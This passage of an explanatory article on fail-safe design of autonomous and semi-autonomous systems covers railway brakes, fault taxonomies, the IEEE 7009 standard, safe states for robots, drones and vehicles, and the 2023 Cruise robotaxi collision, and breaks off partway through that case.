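# Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems: What a Design Standard Can and Cannot Guarantee

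## Background: failure, fail-safe design and safety standards

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that a failure leaves it in a condition with little risk of harm. Lifts and railway signals have long depended on it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, extended the idea to machines that act with little or no human control when it published IEEE 7009-2024, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems (IEEE, 2024). Engineers give special meanings to a few ordinary-looking words, including "fail-safe" and "safe", and what a buyer or regulator can conclude from such a standard depends on those meanings.

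### The railway air brake

George Westinghouse patented his first air brake for trains in 1869. A compressor on the locomotive sent air down a pipe to the cars, and the pressure forced the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the train was left without brakes.

In the early 1870s Westinghouse reversed this arrangement. In his automatic brake, each car carries its own tank of compressed air and a control valve called the triple valve. Pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. When the pressure drops, the valve on each car lets air from that car's tank into the brake cylinder, and the brakes go on. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' landmark entry *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, the entire train would halt if air escaped or if cars separated.

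The new brake changed what happened after a hose burst, though it did nothing to prevent bursts. A design is fail-safe if a failure leads to a state with little risk of harm. Reliability, or how rarely a design fails, is a separate property, so a fail-safe brake may still fail often and strand its passengers every time.

British law soon adopted the principle. Under the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, the Board of Trade, a government department, could order railway companies to fit passenger trains with a brake "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". But almost eighty years later, Peacock (1968) remarked in a British Rail research paper, *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, that the fail-safe quality of railway brakes had "never been precisely defined".

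The automatic brake does not protect a train against "any failure". On 5 July 2013 a locomotive engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He released the automatic brakes and relied on seven hand brakes and the locomotives' own air brakes, which hold only while they have pressure. That night firefighters shut down the one running locomotive to put out an engine fire, and this stopped the air supply. Air then leaked from the train at about 1 pound per square inch per minute. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014), that was too slow to set off the automatic brakes. The train rolled 7.2 miles into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded. The board's full investigation report puts the deaths at 47. The board listed 18 causes and contributing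 factors, including too few hand brakes and weak oversight of the railway, so the brake's design is only part of the explanation. Still, the case shows that a claim of fail-safety needs to specify which failures it covers. The automatic brake is fail-safe against a burst hose or a parted train, but it was not fail-safe against a slow leak on a parked train with no compressor running.

### Fault, error and failure

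*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

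In a car with an electronic controller that steers the wheels, a cracked solder joint in the angle sensor is a fault, and it may lie dormant for years. When vibration opens the crack, the controller stores a wrong steering angle, which is an error. If the wheels then turn the wrong way, the steering has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because a fresh reading overwrites the wrong one or two other sensors outvote it.

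The chain also runs from part to whole. The sensor's failure is a fault in the steering system, and the steering system's failure is a fault in the car. Each step gives designers a place to break the chain. But a single event can start several chains. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that causes errors in more than one component. When one event disables several supposedly independent parts, engineers call this a common-cause failure.

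A system can fail even when none of its parts is broken. In the same taxonomy, a service fails either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was meant to do.

### Stopping, carrying on and degrading

Fault tolerance is the ability to deliver a specified function despite one or more specified faults. Three flight computers that make the same calculation and discard any answer that differs from the other two are a fault-tolerant design. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the use of more specific terms, such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational", and finds that their meanings overlap and sometimes contradict each other. It also finds that ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, does not define them. Two authors outside the car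 industry used "fail-safe" for a system intended never to fail.

In Stolte and colleagues' own scheme, *f* stands for any combination of faults that a system can suffer. A system is in a safe state when it poses no unreasonable risk. The operability *o*(*f*) equals 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it stays in a safe state but no longer does its job, and −1 otherwise. If the system still does its job, they compare its available performance, *p*ₐ(*f*), with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, expected of a fault-free system.

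| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | Steering with two motors, either of them strong enough alone, after one motor fails |
| Fail-degraded | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙₒₘ | A car engine's limp-home mode, which allows the trip to continue at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o*(*f*) = 0 | A train that its automatic air brake stops after a hose bursts |
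| Fail-unsafe | *o*(*f*) = −1 | A moving train with Westinghouse's 1869 brake after a hose bursts |

Some engineers call fail-degraded design "graceful degradation". Many authors use "fail-operational" more broadly than this table does, for any system that keeps working after a failure, even with reduced function. In that sense, a gracefully degrading design is also fail-operational.

The label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose one of the two steering motors develops a fault and its protective mechanism cuts its torque to zero. That motor has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car requires, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely.

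Stolte and colleagues also insist that each label holds only for stated combinations of faults. A single uncovered combination invalidates a label given to the whole system, and a system with only 20 possible faults has 2²⁰ combinations, over a million. Designers therefore work from a fault hypothesis, a stated assumption about which faults a design must withstand, how many, and how fast they can occur. Car makers regularly assume one fault at a time, which reduces the million cases to 20 but leaves the rest without a guarantee. The failure limit is the boundary of faults and conditions beyond which the design can no longer reach a safe state.

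### Hazard, harm, risk and safety

"Little risk of harm" also needs a definition. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the automotive one, which comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It is a series of terms, each defined using the next.

Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or other behaviour that the designers did not intend. A hazardous event is a hazard combined with a situation. For example, a car's failure to slow when the driver presses the brake pedal is a hazard, which becomes a hazardous event when the car is approaching a busy crossing. That event is much more serious than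 the same failure in a car moving slowly across an empty yard.

A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can estimate how often a brake will fail and how badly the failure will hurt someone, but they cannot measure whether that risk is acceptable. The same machine's risk can also be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another.

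ISO 26262 defines harm and malfunction narrowly, excluding property damage from the first and behaviour that matches the designers' intent from the second. Koopman and Widen point out the implicit assumption that a system which perfectly carries out its design intent will be safe. A companion standard, ISO 21448, fills much of this gap by covering hazards that come from incomplete requirements or technical limits, such as a sensor with too short a range. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts losses other than injury to people, including property damage, environmental damage and injury to animals.

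None of these definitions equates safety with zero risk. Avižienis and colleagues hold that faults are unavoidable and that systems are therefore "never totally" safe. Calling a system safe means accepting its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after designers have taken all their protective measures.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems

An autonomous system chooses and carries out its actions without a person directing each one. A semi-autonomous system does part of the task on its own and relies on a person for the rest, often to take over when something fails. Car engineers tend to avoid the word "autonomous", and SAE Update (2022) reported that it is deprecated in the industry's main vocabulary, SAE International's *J3016* (2021). *J3016* sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to how the person and the system divide the driving tasks.

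The division matters most when something breaks. The fallback is the action or person that takes over when normal operation fails. A Level 3 car, semi-autonomous in the terms above, drives itself, but a person must be ready to step in. In one of SAE International's examples, a tyre bursts, and the person feels the car handling badly, takes the wheel and pulls onto the shoulder. A Level 4 car is autonomous and must handle the failure without a person's help. When one of its computing modules fails, a redundant module brings the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip.

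Both have an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which the system is designed to work. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on one military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Conventional machines have such limits too, but people enforce them, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that without a human operator, enforcing the limits falls to the machine by default. It must not start a trip outside its domain, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event, such as sudden bad weather, takes it outside the domain during a trip.

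### What a standard is

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes requirements, recommendations or definitions for others to follow. Committees draft the text, put it to a ballot and deal with the objections. Their members are mostly engineers from companies that make or use the product, along with academics, officials and staff from testing firms. National standards bodies cast the votes in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), while IEEE and SAE International work through individual experts.

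In a design standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a developer must meet to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the developer may decline, and "may" marks a permission. For example, if a clause uses "shall" to require that a robot detect the loss of its radio link, a robot that never detects the loss does not conform, but it could if the clause used "should" instead.

Conformance means meeting a standard's requirements, and a company can declare it on its own. In certification, someone formally confirms that claim, typically an independent body that has examined the product or the company's processes. Regulation is law, and it binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. Most standards are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them compulsory.

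The categories mix in practice. American carmakers certify their own vehicles to the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which are regulations despite the name. Koopman and Widen describe them as specific tests for specific safety features. If the US road safety regulator finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, it can act even against a car that passes every test.

Standards also differ in what they require developers to produce. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262, its adaptation to road vehicles, prescribe a process in which developers identify hazards, rate them, and follow design and checking steps that are stricter for higher ratings. A performance standard sets a result that an outsider can measure, such as a vehicle's maximum stopping distance from a given speed, and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. UL 4600 requires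 a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

### A delivery robot

A hypothetical delivery robot illustrates these distinctions. It is knee-high, has six wheels, and carries groceries along the pavements of one town at walking pace. It navigates with cameras and a range sensor, and detects people and obstacles with a neural network, which is software that has learned from example pictures. Its ODD is a mapped district in daylight, without snow or ice. The robot acts on its own along the pavement, but at each road it stops and waits for a remote operator to approve the crossing. The operator watches through the robot's cameras over the mobile network and also helps when it gets stuck. The robot is therefore semi-autonomous, although no one steers it for most of the trip.

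The delivery robot's brakes work on Westinghouse's principle, but with electric current instead of air pressure. Current holds the brakes off, and springs apply them when the current stops. If a battery cable works loose on a wide pavement, the robot halts, and the worst likely result is a late delivery and an obstacle to walk around. On a narrow pavement, the same halt may force a wheelchair user into the road.

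The neural network complicates the fault hypothesis. Designers can list the ways a cable or a motor may fail, but no comparable list exists for the network, which may overlook a child in an unusual costume even when every part is working as built. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, note that such software's behaviour depends on both training and operational data, and that further training changes it enough to make earlier proofs of safety obsolete. After an update that trains the robot to recognise scooters, engineers therefore can't rely on earlier evidence of how well it recognises children.

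The road crossings are harder still. If the cable works loose when the robot is halfway across, the springs lock the wheels as designed, and the robot stops in a traffic lane without power for its lights or its link to the operator.

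## IEEE 7009: the standard for fail-safe design

IEEE 7009-2024, the IEEE standard for fail-safe design, is 45 pages long. Its scope names no industry, so it could apply to a delivery robot or a cargo ship, while ISO 26262 applies only to road vehicles. IEEE 7009 is free to download through the IEEE GET Program. Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group that developed it, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in a companion note, *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base* (2024). The account below relies only on the public record, which covers the standard's scope, history and sources but not its individual clauses.

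### From project to standard

In 2016 IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which led to a series of standards projects numbered from P7000 upwards. (The "P" stands for project, and IEEE drops it when it approves the standard.) *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists projects on the transparency of autonomous systems, on machines that "nudge" people's behaviour or emotions, and on handling ethical concerns during design. P7009 is closer to traditional safety engineering than these. IEEE's Reliability Society sponsored it jointly with the Computer Society's committee for software and systems engineering standards.

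The project began with an authorisation form, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017). The applicants justified the new standard by writing that systems which "remain operational after an intended or unintended malfunction" can harm users, society and the environment. They wanted to give developers, installers and operators clear technical criteria for ending a failed or compromised operation safely. They also stated that no other standard or project had a similar scope. IEC 61508 already covered safety-related electronic systems in general, but according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a main difficulty in applying existing standards to autonomous systems is that they take too little account of uncertainty and autonomy.

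The applicants were worried about machines that carry on when they should stop, but an autonomous machine may have to do a lot before it reaches a safe state. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a research workshop, describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no satellite positioning and may lose its signal. The drone would fall if it cut its motors, so the engineers worked on making it retrace its path and land. That return flight is itself a fail-safe mechanism, and it has to work when something else on the drone has failed.

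Volunteers wrote the standard. The form listed Danit Gal as chair and an expected total of about 30 active participants. Wallace was vice-chair before becoming chair in 2020, according to *Ain’t Misbehavin’*, IEEE UK and Ireland's notice for one of his lectures. He is also head of software engineering for the naval ships division of BAE Systems, a defence company.

The work took much longer than the applicants had planned. They expected to send a draft to ballot in December 2018 and submit the result for approval in October 2019. The ballot opened in November 2023 and closed in March 2024. IEEE's standards board approved the text on 20 May 2024, and IEEE published it on 5 July, seven years after the project began.

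### The missing scale

The first sentence of the scope statement in the 2017 form describes "a practical, technical baseline of specific methodologies and tools" for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. The third and final sentence presents the standard as a basis for developers, users and regulators to design such mechanisms in a "robust, transparent, and accountable manner". Both sentences appear word for word in the scope that IEEE published in 2024.

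The second sentence was removed. It said the standard would provide ways to measure, test and certify how safely a system fails, graded "on a scale from weak to strong", along with guidance on improving systems that performed badly. The public record gives no reason for the removal and no exact date, but the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry quotes the old sentence above an IEEE copyright line for 2022, which suggests that it was still in place that year.

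That entry, last updated in January 2025, lists the standard as published but still shows the old scope. So does the entry at StandICT.eu, another catalogue of standards. A buyer who relied on either would expect a grading scheme that IEEE's scope statement no longer mentions. But a scope statement is only a summary, so the standard may still contain some test procedures despite the missing sentence.

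A grade would have helped people who don't design machines. A town council could have compared two delivery robots by their grades, and a regulator could have set a minimum grade. Without grades, the council can learn that both robots conform to the standard, but not which of them fails more safely.

A single grade seems unlikely to work across all kinds of machine, whatever IEEE's reason for dropping it. Suppose one robot stops safely when its battery cable works loose but keeps moving when its camera image freezes, and a second robot does the reverse. Which robot has the stronger fail-safe design depends on how often each fault occurs and what is around the robot when it does. Stolte and colleagues attach their labels to stated combinations of faults for much the same reason. To grade a whole system, an assessor would have to choose which faults count and how much weight to give each, and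 weights that suit a pavement robot would not suit a mine drone.

IEEE is open to graded standards. Its transparency project, P7001, set out to define "measurable, testable levels" of transparency, and IEEE has since ratified it as a standard, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* reports. Transparency may be easier to grade than fail-safety, because an inspector can check whether a robot records its decisions during normal operation, whereas its ability to fail safely shows only when something goes wrong.

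The wider field still has few shared methods for scoring autonomous systems. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues complain of a lack of shared benchmarks and list standardised scoring rubrics among the things to produce within ten years. They describe IEEE 7009 and ISO 26262 as "initial guidance".

### The 2021 paper

Two of that workshop's organisers, with six co-authors, had earlier written a paper on the standard's objectives, its approach and the issues under discussion. They presented it at a software reliability conference in October 2021, while the working group was still drafting the standard. The eight authors included Gal, Wallace and researchers from Maynooth University, the University of Manchester and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory.

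Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, name three sources of failure in autonomous systems: parts wearing out, stress from the operating environment, and an inadequate model of that environment. Westinghouse would have recognised the first two, but the third is more typical of autonomous machines, which act on an internal model of their surroundings. If roadworks have removed a ramp that is still on a delivery robot's map, the robot may drive off the kerb even though every part is working. A fail-safe mechanism that checks only for broken parts would not catch this. It would also need to detect differences between the map and the robot's actual surroundings.

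The paper also works through two use cases, one from a highly regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector. Systems in lightly regulated sectors can still be high-risk. At the workshop behind the 2026 report, one group of participants scored a set of autonomous systems from 0 to 5 on several characteristics. All the systems scored 4 or 5 for risk, but their scores for the regulation of their sectors ranged from 1 to 5. The participants called these scores subjective, and they chose the systems for discussion, not as a representative sample. Still, the range suggests that the same standard may have to supplement enforced rules in heavily regulated sectors and guide developers in lightly regulated ones, where they may have little other written guidance.

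In its digital library, IEEE (2024) lists index terms for the standard that include "anomalous behavior", "residual risk", "acceptable risk", "regulatory context" and "consideration of context". These terms are consistent with a document that treats some risk as unavoidable and takes a system's setting into account. They are weak evidence, though, because they show which subjects come up in the text and not what it requires.

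### The evidence base

The working group also compiled a list of published literature to consult while it developed the standard. Wallace released the list as the *7009X Evidence Base* (August 2024). It contains 505 sources, which he sorts into five categories adapted from a model used in evidence-based healthcare.

| Category and type of information | Share of the list | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|
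| Synthesis (systematic) | 72% | 365 |
| Studies (empirical) | 14% | 70 |
| Standards (reference) | 9% | 44 |
| Synopsis (summary) | 4% | 20 |
| Systems (operational) | 1% | 6 |

Nearly three quarters of the sources are syntheses of earlier work. The *7009X Evidence Base* includes surveys of fault diagnosis, anomaly detection and methods for monitoring software while it runs. It also contains Avižienis and colleagues' taxonomy of faults, errors and failures, all seven parts of IEC 61508, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, and a tongue-in-cheek medical review of randomised trials of parachutes.

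Many of the 505 sources were added late, so the total does not measure the evidence behind the standard. The working group formalised the list only in December 2022, to help members review drafts, when it held 263 sources. The last version before the ballot, in June 2023, held 322. Much of the later growth came when Wallace merged in a second list, for a follow-on standard.

Some of the most striking entries are the investigation reports on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, the first Ariane 5 rocket launch and the loss of Air France flight 447. These also first appear in version 2.1, which Wallace compiled after the ballot had closed. He says this version added sources that had been available to the working group before it formalised the list, so members may have known these reports well or not used them at all.

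Wallace cautions that including a source in the list does not imply that it influenced the standard, directly or indirectly, and that readers should "avoid confusing correlation with causation". He adds that neither the list nor his introduction to it represents an official position of IEEE or the working group.

The format of the list supports his claim. Each entry gives a source's year, title and link, the list it came from and the version in which it first appeared, but none connects the source to a clause of the standard. The list is good evidence that the working group had access to a wide range of research, but it cannot show that research supports any particular requirement.

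### The follow-on project, P7009.1

On 12 November 2024 IEEE authorised a follow-on project, P7009.1, on interventions when a system behaves anomalously. Wallace's working group is also responsible for this project, which covers systems already in operation rather than their design, the subject of IEEE 7009. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the project's scope as defining capabilities that help such systems preserve "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

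These capabilities are meant to form part of an operational safety management system, the procedures, responsibilities and records that an organisation uses to control risk from day to day. They would provide a basis for intervening when a system behaves anomalously. The scope gives no examples, but suppose that after a software update the town's delivery robots begin to halt at shadows on the pavement. No part has failed and each halt may be harmless, but the pattern shows that something is wrong, and the next halt might come in the middle of a road. The company could keep the robots off road crossings, restore the old software or withdraw the fleet while its engineers look for the cause. The designers could not have specified all of this in advance, because the problem became visible only once many robots were at work.

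The literature search for the follow-on project also suggests this. Wallace's search terms include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident". Many of the sources he lists come from healthcare, where researchers have studied incident reports, patient complaints and medication errors to learn from them. His warning about influence applies to these sources too, and the search terms were still changing when he published them.

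Wallace's lecture notice mentions "extensions" to IEEE 7009, but P7009.1 is the only one IEEE lists for his working group. Its status is "Active PAR", meaning that IEEE has authorised the project but has not yet approved a standard. In June 2026 Farrell and colleagues still described it as forthcoming. Developers cannot yet claim conformance to it, because IEEE's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires every draft to carry a notice ruling out that use.

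## The safe state: what a system should fail into

Whether a machine has a built-in fail-safe response or an operator steps in later, it has to end up in some condition. A safe state is a condition that the system can hold and in which it poses an acceptably low risk. For a train with Westinghouse's brake, the obvious safe state is standing still on the track. The safe state is not obvious for a drone in the air or a car in the middle of a junction, and a designer who chooses badly can make a failure worse.

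### Three conditions

The machine must have a safe state available, one in which the risk is acceptably low in its present surroundings. It must be able to reach that state from where it is, using only what still works after the failure, and hold it until help arrives. In each example below, one of these conditions is not met.

Suppose the delivery robot's cameras and range sensor all fail halfway across a busy road. If the robot stays where it is, a driver may hit it or swerve into someone else. If it drives on, it may knock over a pedestrian it can no longer detect. Neither option carries an acceptably low risk, so the robot has no safe state at that moment.

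When the battery cable works loose on the same crossing, the robot has no power to reach the pavement three metres away, where it could stand safely all day. Even with power, it might not get there in time. At walking pace it needs about two seconds to cover three metres, and a car may be only one second away. Some engineers call a state recoverable if the system can still get from it to safety.

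The oil train at Nantes was in its safe state, standing still, but could not stay stopped as air leaked from its brakes. A drone has a similar problem, since it can hover only until its battery runs down.

All three conditions concern the surroundings as much as the machine. A requirement that a robot "shall stop" when it detects a fault specifies an action, but whether stopping leads to a safe state depends on where the robot stops.

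### Machines that must keep acting

Lifts, trains and most factory robot arms are safe when stopped. Once their brakes hold and their motors have no power, they are unlikely to hurt anyone. Designers can therefore make any loss of power or signal stop the machine, as Westinghouse did.

An aircraft's safe state is parked on the ground, but an aircraft in flight can get there only by flying. After a failure it must keep enough function to do so, which makes it fail-operational or fail-degraded in Stolte and colleagues' scheme until it has landed. Regulators keep a landing within reach by restricting where aircraft fly. By default, a twin-engined airliner must stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within an hour on one engine. To fly further out, an airline needs special approval, which depends on the reliability of the engines and on equipment such as fire suppression in the cargo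 hold. The fault hypothesis is mainly that one engine fails. If both fail, the aircraft can only glide and may not reach the nearest airport.

Some medical devices have no safe off state. A patient who cannot breathe unaided will die within minutes if the ventilator stops, and a ventilator that keeps running at the wrong pressure can injure the lungs. Manufacturers add a backup battery, an alarm and a valve that opens to room air. The valve helps only patients who can breathe a little on their own, so hospital staff keep a hand-squeezed breathing bag near the bed for the rest. The ventilator has a safe state only as part of a larger system that includes the bag and a nurse close enough to hear the alarm. If the same ventilator fails at home with nobody awake, it may have no safe state.

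An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can make a person with diabetes lose consciousness. Too little causes a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, which can happen within hours because pump users normally take only fast-acting insulin. If the sensor fails, the pump usually falls back to a background rate that the user and a doctor set in advance. This is reasonable on most days, but the pump should stop if the user's glucose is already falling and deliver more if it is high. Without the sensor, it cannot detect either condition.

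### Robots that fall over

Most industrial robots have an emergency stop button, which typically cuts power to the motors. On a two-legged robot, cutting power can cause an accident. In *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a 2026 Mint news report, Michele Silva of a safety engineering firm says that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Some of these robots weigh close to 200 pounds, according to the report. Manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries caused by humanoids, but few of these robots work close to people yet.

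Companies have tried several remedies. The German company Neura Robotics makes a 176-pound model that first tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee joint that stops responding. If it can't, it folds down onto itself instead of toppling. Folding shrinks the area in which the robot can hurt someone, but it presumably requires working joints and some power after something has already failed. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robots on wheels and places the battery and electronics in the base, which restores a safe state that needs no power. The American manufacturer Agility has robots at a car-parts factory that work inside a plastic enclosure, where they can still fall but nobody is standing beside them.

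The existing standards did not cover this hazard in factories. A proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, Britain's national standards body, explains that the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks leave out self-balancing industrial robots. ISO approved the project, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, described the reasoning behind it in a February 2026 ZDNet Korea report, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The experts could not agree on a definition of "humanoid", since robots vary in their number of arms and legs and some have wheels, so they decided to group machines by what happens when the power goes off.

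ISO's published scope accordingly covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 the document was a committee draft, an early version on which the responsible committee's members comment, so manufacturers cannot yet claim conformance to it. Franklin gave May 2028 as the publication target, and Mint's report gives mid-2028.

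ISO 25785-1 will also apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover a humanoid that helps an elderly person at home, even though that person is less able than a factory worker to get out of the way. China may move faster on such robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a consultation that China's industry ministry announced on 2 December 2026 on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids. The plans include standards for mechanical and electrical safety, but the ministry is still consulting on whether to start work on them, so their requirements do not exist yet.

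### A drone that loses its radio link

A drone that loses contact with its pilot but is otherwise working can hover, land where it is, fly home or carry on with its task. Each is the right response in some places. Landing at once is sensible over an empty field but dangerous over a motorway. Many consumer drones climb to a preset height and fly back to their take-off point by satellite navigation. That works well in open country, but a drone under a bridge would climb into the deck.

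The mine-inspection drone has to retrace its path underground. Farrell and colleagues warn that on this return flight it might fly too close to a surface, collide with mine equipment or, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion. The engineers tested the design in a laboratory and in a simulator that models mines with obstacles, including people. They also carried out a dependent failure analysis, which looks for single causes that could disable several functions at once. For example, a rockfall could block both the radio signal and the tunnel, cutting the drone off from its pilot and its return route.

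A lost connection can also affect a whole fleet. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that people attributed to a mobile phone network overloaded during a nearby concert. Stopping may be acceptable when one car loses its connection, but a designer who has assessed only that case doesn't know whether it is acceptable for many cars to stop on the same street.

### The Channel Tunnel fire

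Even well-chosen safe states can conflict. On 18 November 1996, a shuttle train entered the Channel Tunnel from France carrying a burning lorry. The operating rule for a fire was to keep going to the English end and fight it in the open, where smoke could disperse and firefighters could reach the train. The driver followed this rule until a warning light in the cab indicated a fault that might derail the train. The response to that fault was to stop.

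The driver stopped the train in the tunnel. Smoke surrounded it, and the fire damaged the overhead power supply, so the train could not set off again. The 31 passengers and 3 crew members all survived, eventually escaping into the service tunnel, a separate passage that the designers had provided between the two railway tunnels.

Each rule was reasonable for the fault it addressed. The safe state is standing still for a train that may derail and outside the tunnel for a train on fire. The rules conflicted only because both faults seemed to be present at once. Designers who assume that faults occur one at a time can write a full set of such rules without noticing the conflict. That assumption is weakest in a fire, because heat and smoke can damage other equipment and set off its alarms.

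The driver could weigh one danger against the other, though with little time and poor information. An automated train would need an order of priority written in advance. A rule that fire outranks a derailment warning might have worked better that night, but it would be a poor rule if the warning were correct and the train were travelling at full speed.

### The minimal risk condition

An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes the main elements of the *J3016* definition, a "stable stopped" condition that serves "to reduce the risk of crash". Koopman points out that the risk need not be objectively minimal and that safety is explicitly outside the scope of *J3016*. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could meet the definition.

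The driving that takes a vehicle to its safe state is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, a term used in *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026), the robotaxi company Motional's account of its own safety work. The manoeuvre may be as simple as braking in the lane, or it may involve changing lanes, finding a gap at the kerb and parking, all of which need working sensors and steering. A longer manoeuvre can bring the car to a better place to stop, but it gives a damaged car more chances to fail before it gets there.

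The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, handled this trade-off by ranking its cars' malfunctions in five "degraded states". Cars with more severe malfunctions had fewer options for where to stop. In the first state, a car with a harmless fault could stay in service until the end of its shift. In the second, it could finish its trip under stricter limits and return to the depot. In the third, it had to pull over at the roadside, and in the fourth, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. A car in the fifth state had lost its main driving system and braked to a quick stop in its lane.

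### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to look for the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. The reports are very detailed, but neither is independent of Cruise. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report has large gaps where Cruise withheld business secrets. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show the company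 in the best possible light, which makes them more credible when they admit fault than when they excuse it.

The table combines Exponent's findings with Koopman's chronology. It counts the seconds from the moment the Cruise car first touched the woman.

| Time (s) | On the road | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto a crossing against the pedestrian signal | Tracks her correctly and predicts that she will clear the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
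| −4.8 | She is in the next lane, ahead of the Nissan | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the car's path; tracking of her soon becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead | Sends no braking command |
| −0.25 | The car is travelling at 19 mph | Detects "occupied space" ahead, brakes and steers right |
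| 0 | The front bumper hits her | Detects a collision but places it on the car's side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | Treats the position as unacceptable for a final stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off and drags her, reaching 7.7 mph | Carries out a pullover |
| 5.8 | The car is still moving | Enters a degraded state because the wheel rotations do not match |
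| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | – |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman if it had sent a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed in its lane. It nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own figure, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the braking deadline. Koopman argues that the car should have treated a pedestrian collision in the next lane as a warning. Exponent has a stronger argument in its comparison with people, which estimated that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

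On the dragging, however, Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

#### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software could make the car stay put (an "emergency stop") or pull over out of traffic (an "outermost lane stop"), among other responses. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. The software was no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but according to Exponent this did not affect the choice, because the software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable person.

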